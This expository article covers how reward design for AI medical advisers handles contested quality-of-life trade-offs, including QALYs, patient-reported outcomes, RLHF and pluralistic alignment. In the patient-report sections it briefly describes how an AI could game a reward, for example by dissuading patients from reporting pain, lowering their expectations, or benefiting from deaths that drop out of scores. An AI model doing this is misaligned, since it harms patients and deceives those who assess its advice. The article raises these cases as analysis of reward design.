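# Training AI to Advise on Medical Choices That Depend on Contested Judgments of Quality of Life

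## Why some medical advice has no single right answer to train on

Many medical treatments lengthen life but reduce its quality, and patients who understand this tradeoff disagree about whether to accept it. Their disagreement makes it hard for developers to define what counts as good advice when they train an AI system to advise on these choices.

A patient with a serious illness might have to choose between two treatments. Treatment A gives 4 years of life with constant side effects, and treatment B gives 2.5 years in nearly full health. The doctors agree on these figures and the patient understands them. One patient may choose A and another with the same illness and information may choose B, without either being mistaken about the facts.

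Patients disagree about whether to accept a lower quality of life in order to live longer. In *Shared decision-making experiences regarding urinary diversion among Chinese patients*, a study of people facing bladder removal, one participant said that "a longer life is worth a slight reduction in quality of life". A participant in *Understanding Elderly Chinese Cancer Patients in a Multicultural Clinical Setting* said "I'd rather be walking than crawling" and would give up treatment rather than live longer in a poor state.

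The closest measured counterpart to the example comes from Dutch radiotherapy. Van Tol-Geerdink, Stalmeier and colleagues (2006), in *Do patients with localized prostate cancer treatment really want more aggressive treatment?*, offered men a choice between two radiation doses, the higher of which brought more cures and more lasting harm. The 150 men learned about both doses from a decision aid, which is material that sets out the options and their likely effects. According to the companion paper, *Do prostate cancer patients want to choose their own radiation treatment?* (2006), 79% of them accepted the offer to choose, and their doctors then carried out the choice, so these were real treatment decisions. Of the 119 who chose, 75% took the lower dose. Men who gave more weight to survival or cure were much more likely to take the higher dose (odds ratios of 6.7 and 6.9), and men who gave more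 weight to late bowel or urinary damage were much less likely to (0.1 and 0.2).

Age influenced the men's choices but did not determine them. *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences* (Martin, Banks and colleagues, 2025), a review of such studies, reports that 86% of the older men chose the lower dose, though it was predicted to shorten their lives by about one year. Among the younger men, who stood to lose up to four years, 59% still chose it. An adviser who knew only a younger patient's age and diagnosis would have had little better than even odds of guessing which dose he wanted.

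### Probability and utility

A choice like this depends on both probability, the chance that an outcome occurs, and utility, a number for how much a person values that outcome. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) trace the distinction to medical decision analysis, a method with roots in the 1950s. The analyst lists the options and their possible outcomes, assigns each outcome a probability and a utility, multiplies the two, and adds up the products for each option. The option with the highest total, called its expected utility, is the best one for the person whose utilities were used.

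An example with invented numbers shows how probabilities and utilities combine. Suppose that A works as promised for 80% of patients, while the other 20% live only one year, also with side effects. B always delivers its 2.5 good years. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first patient gives A's four years a utility of 80, the single bad year 10, and B's outcome 60. The expected utility of A is then 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66, which is higher than B's 60, so this patient should take A. The second patient differs only in giving A's four years a utility of 50. The expected utility of A is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42, so this patient should take B.

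If better evidence showed that A works in fewer than about 71% of cases, B would become the better option for the first patient. The second patient would refuse A even if it always worked, so no clinical trial could change that decision.

People can disagree about end-of-life treatment even when there are no risks for them to judge differently. In *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness*, Kenny, Street and Hall (2025) showed 1,502 Australian adults the completed histories of hypothetical cancer patients who had already died, including the months each had spent in hospital or at home at various levels of disability, and asked which history was best. Setting aside the respondents who seemed to answer at random (more than a quarter of the sample), 33.5% favoured longer survival however the patient spent it, and 26.1% would accept a shorter life for less time in hospital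 or incapacitated at home. Another 22.5% strongly supported palliative care, which aims at comfort, and 17.9% strongly opposed it. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the researchers chose a model with fewer groups over one that fit better but was harder to interpret. Respondents were also judging other people's deaths rather than planning their own.

People who have had cancer also disagree about whether quality or length of life should come first. Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026), in *Living longer or living better*, surveyed 202 survivors of head and neck cancer at a German hospital. They found that 53.0% put quality of life first, 21.8% put length of life first and 25.2% leaned clearly toward neither. About 61% mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a hard treatment for even a one percent better chance of living longer, and 66% mostly or completely agreed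 that they would choose a treatment that emphasised quality of life if a burdensome one might not extend life. At least a quarter of the survivors must therefore have agreed with both statements.

### Preference-sensitive decisions

A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically reasonable options where the better one depends on how the patient values the outcomes. The term goes back to John Wennberg, who studied why treatment rates differ so much from place to place. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* explains that he distinguished preference-sensitive care from effective care, which has strong enough evidence behind it that every patient who needs it should get it.

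The original case was surgery for benign enlargement of the prostate, which was far more common in some American regions than others in the early 1980s. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* attributes the differences to urologists, who held different theories about the operation and whose patients usually followed their advice. Later studies found that surgery made urination easier but caused far more incontinence and sexual dysfunction than doctors had realized. On average, patients wanted fewer operations than surgeons were performing, but individual patients valued the outcomes very differently. Most decisions had depended on how the urologist valued those outcomes. This matters for AI because an adviser's own values had passed for medical judgment, without anyone needing to intend it.

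*Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* distinguishes two reasons a decision can be preference-sensitive. Either the evidence is too thin to show which option works better, or the evidence is good but patients differ about how desirable the outcomes are. The choice between A and B is of the second kind, so more research would not remove the disagreement. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* acknowledges that every medical decision could be called preference-sensitive, since a patient can always opt to do nothing. It is therefore more useful to treat preference sensitivity as a matter of degree, with the choice between A and B near the high end.

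### What a reward has to contain

Developers shape a language model's advice partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The advice the model learns to give therefore depends on where the scores come from.

In fields such as mathematics, a computer can check a model's answer, and the check supplies the reward for training. For questions without such a check, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks this method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human judgments of its answers, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model,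 to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), sets out the formula behind the usual reward model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the wider the gap, the more likely the person is to prefer the answer with the higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards to best fit the recorded comparisons.

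Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer recommending treatment A to an equally well-written answer recommending B. The formula scores A's answer about 0.41 higher. Further training pushes the model toward A, including in conversations with people who resemble the other 40 raters. Those 40 made no error, but the single score can't represent their reasons. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that the method fits an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise.

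The raters may be few, and they need not be patients. Yu and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way with human input from about 40 contractors. In their account, asking which values a model encodes means asking whose values they are.

Health developers increasingly replace the overall judgment with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. One reason is that good health answers have many dimensions and depend on context, so they are hard to capture in a single signal (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, *Health-SCORE*, 2026). A rubric makes the standard visible, but somebody still has to write it, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes two ways to do so. For research questions with a known answer, the developers inserted that answer into the criterion for a correct decision. For open-ended conversations, they used HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations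 for which physicians wrote the criteria and set the points. The choice between A and B has no known answer to insert, and a physician who awarded points for recommending A would be doing what the urologists did.

Developers can avoid this problem by training only where physicians agree. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports training on a subset of HealthBench limited to criteria with strong agreement among physicians, such as referring emergencies and responding properly to uncertainty. This gives a cleaner training signal, and an adviser needs those habits. But filtering for agreement tends to discard the contested judgments, so any leaning the model has on them would have to come from elsewhere in its training.

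### The growth-hormone case

Yu and colleagues showed early on how readily a model's advice can follow one party's values. They began with a case where they consider treatment uncontroversial, an 8-year-old boy with very low growth hormone and a mutation that explains it. Their harder case was a 14-year-old boy whose height had always been at the 10th percentile, with a hormone peak of 8 nanograms per millilitre, no relevant mutation and a bone age of 15. Experts disagree about what hormone level counts as a deficiency, but Yu and colleagues argue that at least as much of the controversy comes from the trade-off. The boy might think a possible gain of 2 centimetres is worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor or the company paying for them might not.

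The researchers gave the hard case to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in three separate sessions. Writing as the boy's endocrinologist, the model produced a letter asking the insurer to approve treatment. It wrote a refusal as the insurer, and as his parents it wrote that he was developing well and did not need the hormone. The medical facts were identical each time, but the endocrinologist's letter cited the bone age of 15 as a reason to start soon, while the insurer's cited it as a sign of normal growth.

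Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reads too much into the case when it says that a new frame of reference changed the model's "moral and clinical judgment". Two of the prompts specified which position to take, since one asked for a request for approval and another for a letter discouraging the boy. A person could write both without changing their mind. The insurer's letter is better evidence, because that prompt asked only for a reply to the physician and GPT-4 wrote a refusal without being told to. The demonstration shows that a role can strongly influence a model's answers. It gives little information about what the model would recommend without an assigned role, although Yu and colleagues note that it would have some default. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), one of whom also co-wrote the 2024 article, have since measured models' values from clinical decisions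 in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*

### Presenting, adopting or matching values

If a model can express several sets of values, its developers have to decide how it should use them. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism, and each would lead the model to advise the patient choosing between A and B in a different way.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents A and B as reasonable choices and explains why informed people take each.
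- **Steerable pluralism:** the model recommends B to a patient who says that feeling well matters more than extra time, and A to a patient who says the reverse.
- **Distributional pluralism:** if 60% of a reference population would choose A, the model recommends A in 60% of conversations and B in the rest.

The first name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of views that the public finds acceptable. Someone has to decide which views fall within that range, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that deciding badly produces false balance. Steering includes personalization, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but the growth-hormone letters are a reminder that insurers can steer a model too. Matching a population's views makes sense for simulating a survey, but a patient with one decision to make would in effect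 get an answer drawn at random from those views.

### Four definitions of success

A model's form of pluralism determines whose views it expresses, but a reward also requires a definition of success. There are four main proposals. The first scores advice by its expected outcome in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a weight for the patient's health during it. The second uses patient-reported outcomes, so advice succeeds when the people who follow it later report better symptoms, functioning or quality of life. The third counts advice as successful when it favours the option that best serves the individual patient's own values. The fourth is based on shared decision-making, so success depends on whether the clinician and patient compared the options and chose in light of the patient's informed preferences, regardless of which treatment they chose.

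## First position: score outcomes on one common scale, the QALY

Suppose life with treatment A's side effects has a weight of 0.6 and life after treatment B has a weight of 0.9, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. A then yields 4 years × 0.6 = 2.4 QALYs, and B yields 2.5 years × 0.9 = 2.25 QALYs. An AI rewarded for total QALYs would recommend A, because it yields 0.15 more QALYs, or about eight weeks of full health.

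That margin depends heavily on the weight for A's side effects, and B would score higher at any weight below about 0.56. When a patient's health changes over time, the formula adds up the QALYs from each period: QALYs = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …, where each t is the number of years spent in a state of health and each w is the weight for that state. If A gives four years to only 80% of patients and one year to the rest, as in the earlier expected-utility example, its expected yield is 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.04 QALYs, and B scores higher.

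### The economists' case

Health services have to compare treatments that do different things. A cancer drug may add months of life while a migraine drug removes pain, and no clinical measurement covers both. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to fund, uses QALYs to make the comparison.

Defenders of the QALY argue that people make the trade-off even when they don't put a number on it. A health service that funds the cancer drug and turns down the migraine drug has weighed months of life against pain. The urologists who decided for their patients how bad incontinence was also made a trade-off of this kind. An AI trained on raters' overall preferences would make such trade-offs too, but nobody could look up the weights it had learned. With a QALY reward, someone who thinks 0.6 is too high a score for life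 with A's side effects can dispute that number directly.

Outsiders can also check how the weights were produced, and sometimes they reject the results. Researchers published a new set of weights for England in 2018, but NICE declined to use it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the quality of the data and the modelling. According to NICE's *Case for adopting the new UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a separate team reviewed the study plan for the next set, examined the data at several points and tested whether the results could be reproduced.

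The remaining argument for the scale is that it is fair, because a year in a given state of health counts the same whether a banker or a cleaner lives it. NICE departs from this for severe conditions by multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, but it publishes the multipliers and the rules for applying them. Disability advocates dispute that the scale is fair, because it gives less credit for extending the life of someone who cannot return to full health.

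### Where the weights come from

Economists get the weights by asking people what they would give up for better health. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks the respondent to compare living in it for ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If the shorter life is then six years, 10 × w = 6 × 1, so the weight w is 0.6.

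People judge some health states to be worse than being dead. For these states, the composite version of the method adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the bad state. If a respondent judges those twenty years to be only as good as six years of full health, the bad state gets a weight of −0.4, since 10 + 10 × (−0.4) = 6.

A standard gamble uses risk instead of time to measure the weight. The respondent chooses between living in the health state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. If the two seem equally good when the treatment has a 60% chance of working, the weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. People who dislike risking death will demand better odds, which raises the weight. The same person can therefore give a state a higher weight in the gamble than in the time trade-off.

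To apply such weights to patients, researchers need a standard description of health. NICE prefers the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients rate their problems in each area from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit profiles, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state.

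A value set turns each profile into a weight by subtracting an amount from 1 for every problem the patient reports, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. Suppose a patient on treatment A has the profile 21332. With invented deductions of 0.06 for slight trouble walking, 0.10 for moderate trouble with usual activities, 0.14 for moderate pain and 0.10 for slight anxiety, the weight is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

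No survey could ask about all 3,125 states. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 UK adults about 102 of them and fitted a statistical model to estimate the rest. Each person valued ten states by time trade-off, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The choice of model can also affect the weights. The older UK value set, for a version of the questionnaire with three levels per question, subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state that included an extreme problem. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, point out that this affected 211 of its 243 states. An AI trained on those weights would have received an extra 0.269 in reward for relieving a patient's only extreme problem, but not for relieving one of two.

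### When QALYs match a person's preferences

Even with accurate weights, the QALY formula ranks a person's options correctly only if that person's preferences meet certain conditions, which Joseph Pliskin and colleagues worked out in 1980.

One condition is utility independence. A person's ranking of longer and shorter lives must not depend on the state of health they are lived in, and their ranking of health states must not depend on how long those states last. A woman might prefer ten healthy years to five but, if she were constantly breathless, want one year to put her affairs in order and dread having five. No single weight for breathlessness can express these preferences, because a positive weight makes five breathless years better than one, and a negative weight makes one breathless year worse than none.

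Another condition is constant proportional trade-off, which means that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health, however long they have left. Someone with a weight of 0.6 should be willing to give up 16 years out of 40, 4 out of 10, or about five months out of one year. A patient with a year to live may refuse to give up even a week. For her, a weight taken from a question about ten years is too low, and an AI trained on a QALY reward would steer her toward shorter, healthier options that she doesn't want. The choice between A and B involves two and a half to four years, so the condition matters there too.

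The formula also requires risk neutrality over life years. In a fixed state of health, five certain years must be exactly as good as an even chance of one year or nine. But a man whose daughter is getting married in two years has a good reason to take the five certain years, because the gamble carries a 50% chance that he dies before the wedding.

If health varies over a lifetime, the value of the whole lifetime must also equal the sum of the values of its parts. This condition does not hold for a patient who finds a bad year easier to bear when good years follow it.

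ECHOUTCOME, a research project with European Commission funding, asked 1,361 people in four countries 14 questions about health and survival. It reported in 2013 that their answers did not fit the assumptions behind the QALY. The respondents came from academia, so they represented patients poorly. Officials at NICE and elsewhere replied that the study was limited, that economists already knew about these problems and that the alternatives to the QALY were worse. The last reply is persuasive for a health service, which needs some common measure to divide a budget, but less so for an adviser who can ask one patient about the wedding.

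### From QALYs to a reward

Treatment is often a series of decisions, which researchers model as a Markov decision process, the mathematical framework that also underlies reinforcement learning. The model includes the states a patient can be in, the available treatments, the probability that each treatment moves the patient from one state to another, and a reward. A standard method, backward induction, finds the treatment with the highest expected total reward in each state. It starts with the last decision, works out the best choice for every state, and uses those results to solve each earlier decision in turn.

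QALYs fit easily into this framework. The reward for each period is its length in years multiplied by the weight for the patient's health, and it is zero after death. Three months at a weight of 0.6 give a reward of 0.15. The rewards over the whole course of treatment add up to the patient's QALYs.

Maass and Kim (2017), in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities*, list the QALY among the measures their model could use, but their simulations use a simpler reward that shows what the weights do. They score the tumour (τ) and the side effects of treatment (φ) from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning death. In each of three periods the doctor chooses one of these options:

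- An aggressive treatment, available only once, has a 70% chance of improving the tumour score by one point and a 60% chance of worsening side effects by one.
- A milder treatment has a 60% chance of improving the tumour score and a 40% chance of worsening side effects.
- With no treatment, side effects have a 60% chance of improving and the tumour has a 70% chance of getting worse.

The reward is c × (100 − φ²) + (1 − c) × (100 − τ²), where c is the weight on side effects. Maass and Kim found that lowering c made the recommendations more aggressive.

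A single patient is enough to show the effect. Suppose that one period remains, the tumour is at 7, side effects are at 5, and the doctor has not yet used the aggressive treatment. With equal weights, the milder treatment gives an expected 70.6 points for side effects and 58.8 for the tumour, which average to 64.7. The same calculation for each option and three values of c gives these expected rewards, with the best option in bold:

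| Weight on side effects (c) | Aggressive treatment | Milder treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | **62.9** | 62.7 | 53.8 |
| 1/2 | 64.3 | **64.7** | 60.5 |
| 2/3 | 65.6 | 66.7 | **67.1** |

The patient and the probabilities are the same in every row, but the recommendation differs in each one. Maass and Kim chose the probabilities for illustration, so the table can't guide cancer treatment, but it does show that a developer who sets c has made a medical recommendation, perhaps without realizing it.

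Their reward also lacks the QALY's fixed value for being dead. With equal weights, a patient who dies of the tumour without side effects scores 50, while a living patient with both scores at 8 gets 36. Maximizing this reward could therefore favour the death. On the QALY scale, reward stops accumulating at death, and living longer lowers the total only if the patient is in a state with a negative weight.

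The model's recommendations also depend on when the reward is given. The formula above scores only the patient's condition after the last period, so suffering along the way doesn't lower the score unless it persists. When Maass and Kim added a reward for low side effects in every period, the model more often recommended no treatment and delayed the aggressive option until the end. A QALY reward is closer to this version because it also counts every period.

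Developers could instead reward survival alone. If the reward is years alive, A scores 4 and B scores 2.5, however bad A's side effects are. If the reward is survival to a fixed date, the result depends on the date. A and B tie at two years, because both patients are alive, but only A is rewarded at three years. Survival is easy to read from medical records, and rewarding it suits emergencies in which nearly everyone wants to be saved. But for a choice like the one between A and B, it leaves out quality of life, which is the only thing the patients disagree about.

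A reward can also include more than health. *Finding Optimal Cancer Treatment using Markov Decision Process to Improve Overall Health* (Deb, Dalal and Basak, 2020) uses a reward that represents the patient's ability to return to a normal life after cancer and varies with the patient's social and economic circumstances. In its simulations, the best treatment often depended on what the patient could afford. Such advice may be realistic for someone paying the bill, but it means that two people with the same disease can get different recommendations because one is poorer. A QALY reward with common weights would prevent this unless money changed their medical prospects.

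### What NICE changed in 2026

NICE judges a medicine's value for money by comparing it with current care and dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs. It then compares this figure, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, with a threshold. In December 2025, NICE (2025) announced that the government would raise the standard threshold range from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The new range took effect in April 2026. A medicine that costs £16,000 more than current care and adds half a QALY has a ratio of £32,000 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one.

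NICE expected the change to add three to five medicines or new uses a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends. In November the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026) reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. The threshold affects what the health service will pay for, not how many QALYs A or B yields, so an AI with a QALY reward would give the same advice before and after the change.

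The new value set changes the QALYs themselves. The old weights came from interviews in the early 1990s and the new ones from interviews in 2023. After a consultation, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would use the new set to appraise medicines and write guidelines, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the industry's trade body.

To estimate the effects, Biz and colleagues reran the models behind 39 earlier NICE decisions with the new weights. NICE's *Impact of adopting the EQ-5D-5L value set* gives the median changes:

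| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, improves quality of life only | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The middle row combines seven decisions in which cost per QALY fell and four in which it rose. The bottom row covers treatments for conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE cautions that 11 decisions cannot represent all such medicines. Most of them brought very small QALY gains to begin with, so a modest price cut could offset much of the change, and NICE does not expect a significant loss of access. The trade body, whose analysis of 71 appraisals found the same general pattern, is less sure, and Lamb warns that patients could lose access to some medicines.

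Biz and colleagues found that nearly all the weights rose and that those for poor health rose most, which explains the pattern. Suppose the weight for a bad state rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the weight for a better state stays at 0.8. A drug that gives patients an extra year in the bad state now adds 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5. A drug that moves patients from the bad state to the better one now adds 0.2 QALYs per year instead of 0.3.

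The same shift can reverse the advice on A and B. If the old survey had rated life with A's side effects at 0.55, A would have yielded 2.2 QALYs, less than B's 2.25, and an AI trained on the old weights would recommend B. At the new survey's rating of 0.6, A yields 2.4 QALYs, so an AI trained on the new weights would recommend A, even though the side effects and the patient's length of life have not changed.

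NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* reports that the British public is now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but that the comparison with earlier values also reflects the new questionnaire and better methods of interviewing and modelling. A reward based on a value set can therefore change even if nobody's values have changed. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organization, also reports that anxiety or depression and problems with usual activities now count for relatively more, and problems with mobility and self-care for less. An adviser comparing a drug that causes low mood with one that makes walking difficult could therefore change its recommendation, even though neither drug affects survival.

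Old weights can also stay in use for a long time. In its consultation, NICE proposed to apply the new value set only to evaluations that start after the change, and not to reopen earlier recommendations solely because of it. An AI trained on published guidance would learn both sets of weights with no label to tell them apart. A developer who uses QALYs as a reward needs to record which value set they came from.

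### Budgets and bedside advice

Economists built the QALY to help divide limited budgets, and critics object that advising a patient is a different task. A health service has to weigh one group's benefit against another's, and the public's average view is a reasonable basis for doing so because everyone pays and anyone might fall ill. But a patient choosing between A and B may be taking nothing from anyone else, so there seems to be little reason for the average answer of 1,200 strangers to determine how bad nausea is for her.

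Defenders can reply that people in the valuation interviews consider a choice very close to the patient's. OHE notes that they think about their own health from a personal perspective, while respondents in priority-setting studies consider how the health system should use its resources. When asked the social question about end-of-life care, many people favour improving quality over extending life, whereas the new value set tends to give more weight to extending life. So the weights that NICE uses for budgets come from people imagining a personal choice between longer life and better health, which is the choice the patient faces. This answers the complaint that the interviews used the wrong question for advising a patient, although the answers still come from other people.

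The fuller reply keeps the formula but replaces the public's weights with the patient's own. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online survey to build a personal EQ-5D-5L value set for each of 874 people, then used these sets to predict choices they had made separately. Maass and Kim likewise suggest fitting their model's reward to individual patients. A patient whose weight for A's side effects is 0.5 would get 2.0 QALYs from A, and the advice would switch to B.

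This makes the QALY far more suitable for personal advice, but it gives up part of the original case for it, because outsiders no longer have one published table to audit and the same year of ill health counts differently for different people. The woman who dreads five breathless years would still get bad advice, because the problem is in the formula, not the weights. The common scale remains useful only as a starting point when a patient has said nothing about her values. An AI has to assume something then, and a published average is easier to inspect and correct than whatever leaning training gave the model.

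## Second position: score what patients report about their own lives

Only the patient knows how much pain she is in, how tired she is and whether she can get through a day's work. Supporters of patient-reported outcomes conclude that her own reports, without a clinician's interpretation, are the best evidence of how well a treatment has turned out, and so the best basis for scoring an AI's advice about it.

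Doctors and nurses are poor substitutes for patients in reporting symptoms. Numerous studies have found that care teams miss up to half of their patients' symptoms, according to *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems* (Basch, Charlot and Dueck, 2020). The public is even further from the patient's experience, since most people in a valuation survey are only imagining the patient's state of health.

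### Germany's benefit assessment

In Germany, a company that launches a new medicine has to show that it offers a benefit over existing treatment, and the assessment of that benefit influences the price health insurers pay. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), an independent scientific body, carries out most of these assessments. Under IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025), a medicine benefits patients only if it improves how they feel, function or survive. The assessors draw separate conclusions about deaths, symptoms and complications, and health-related quality of life, then weigh them against each other.

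German assessors score what patients report without converting the results into QALYs. IQWiG does allow QALYs in a separate economic evaluation that can inform price negotiations. Even there, it prefers weights from patients, whereas NICE uses weights from the public.

The assessors still have to decide how much each outcome counts. IQWiG grades an effect by the upper end of its confidence interval, which is roughly the weakest effect that fits the data. If that weakest effect is a 20% reduction in risk, IQWiG calls it "major" when the risk is death, but only "considerable" when the risk is a severe symptom or a decline in quality of life. This ranking is as public and easy to dispute as a QALY weight, but it puts survival first, unlike the patient who prefers B.

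### From answers to a score

Cancer researchers often use a questionnaire from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer. Its fatigue scale has three questions, on needing rest, feeling weak and feeling tired, with answers from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). A patient who answers 2, 3 and 3 has an average of 2.67. Researchers subtract 1, divide by 3 and multiply by 100, which gives a fatigue score of 55.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. They reverse the scales that measure functioning so that a higher score is better.

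A change of one or two points in a score may not matter to the patient. The minimal important difference is the smallest change that patients consider important. Researchers can estimate it by having patients fill in the questionnaire twice and then asking whether they feel better or worse, and by how much. If those who feel "a little better" have improved by 10 points on average, researchers take 10 points as the minimal important difference.

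The choice of threshold can decide whether a treatment appears to work. Böhme, Gerlinger and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies, report in *Patient-reported outcomes in the context of the benefit assessment in Germany* (2021) that IQWiG generally accepts a threshold of 15% of the scale's range and may refuse a smaller one that researchers have already validated. A patient who improves by 12 points on a 100-point scale could therefore meet the validated threshold but miss IQWiG's. If a developer rewarded an AI only for improvements of at least 15 points, the AI would get nothing for helping someone improve by 14. Rewarding every point would avoid this problem but would also reward changes too small for anyone to notice.

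A score of this kind differs from a QALY weight. Two patients with the EQ-5D profile 21332 get the same weight from the public's value set even if one finds her life good and the other finds it unbearable. On the cancer questionnaire, patients also rate their overall quality of life from 1 to 7. If the first patient answered 6 and the second answered 2, they would score 83 and 17 out of 100.

But neither patient has said how many months she would give up to feel better. A patient's report can show what life with A's side effects is like, but not whether a longer life with them is worth more than a shorter, healthier one. A patient also can't report on the treatment she didn't take. Developers would have to estimate how she would have fared on it from trials, which compare group averages.

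### Symptom reports as a prompt for care

The best-known evidence that collecting reports helps patients comes from a trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 766 people starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) to usual care or to reporting 12 common symptoms online, at and between visits. A severe or worsening symptom triggered an email to a nurse, and the oncologist received a symptom history at each visit.

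Median survival was 31.2 months among the patients who reported symptoms and 26.0 months under usual care. After adjustment for age, cancer type and other factors, the death rate was 17% lower in the reporting group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). But the study took place at only one specialist centre, and the researchers added survival as an outcome after the original plan, though before they analysed the data. The planned main outcome, quality of life at six months, also improved.

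A larger trial did not reproduce the survival gain. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRO-TECT trial, which assigned 52 American oncology practices to weekly symptom surveys or usual care and enrolled 1,191 patients. Survival was almost identical in the two groups (hazard ratio 0.99). But physical function deteriorated later in the survey group, after a median of 12.6 months rather than 8.5, and so did quality of life, after 15.6 months rather than 12.2.

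Other results on survival are mixed, so the benefit to survival is less well established than the benefit to daily life. Karsten, Gebert and colleagues tested a similar system at 52 German centres (*Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*). Patients who used it had a 29% lower risk of death, according to Healio's *Alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring improves breast cancer symptom control* (2025). In 2026, researchers at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute also reported longer survival, based on a secondary analysis of a trial across six health systems. But the review *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* found survival data in only 4 of 19 papers, and one of those trials found no significant difference.

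In the New York trial, the reports helped because people acted on them. Nurses responded to 77% of the alerts with a specific step, such as advice, medication, a change of dose or a referral. Patients had good reason to be frank, since a bad report could bring help, and the nurses' task was to treat symptoms, not improve scores. An AI rewarded for reducing reported symptoms would gain as much by persuading a patient not to mention her pain as by getting it treated. These trials support giving patients' reports to whoever is looking after them, but they did not test the reports as a training target.

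### When a patient's standards change

Suppose a keen walker rates his physical condition at 60 before treatment, when he can walk five kilometres. A year later he can manage only 500 metres, but he now compares himself with the other patients on his ward and again gives a 60. Researchers call this change in standards "response shift". His priorities can change too, so that he stops caring about long walks and cares more about evenings with his family. A reward based on his score would not reflect his lost mobility, and an AI could raise its reward by teaching patients to expect less.

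One fix is to ask him at the second survey to rate his earlier condition again, by the standards he uses now. If he puts it at 85, researchers record a fall of 25 points. This relies on his memory, which his later experience may have influenced. Another is to ask concrete questions, such as whether he can walk a kilometre, or to time him walking a set distance.

Both repairs rest on the value judgment that his lost mobility counts as a loss even if he has sincerely stopped minding it. In the uncorrected score, his peace of mind makes up for it. People disagree in the same way about those who adapt to a disability.

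### What score to give death

A harmful treatment can look good because patients who die no longer fill in questionnaires. Suppose five patients score 80 for quality of life and five score 40, so the mean is 60. If the five with lower scores die, the survivors' mean is 80, and an AI trained with this mean as its reward would receive 20 more points.

Developers can prevent this by giving the dead a score, but they have to choose one:

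| Treatment of the five deaths | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80 |
| Repeat each patient's last score | 60 |
| Score each death as 20 | 50 |
| Score each death as 0 | 40 |

If a patient's last score is repeated after she dies, her death doesn't count as a loss. Scoring death as 0 counts it as a loss, but also means that no living patient can be rated worse off than a dead one, however much she suffers. Scoring death as 20 leaves room for states worse than death, and somebody then has to decide which states those are.

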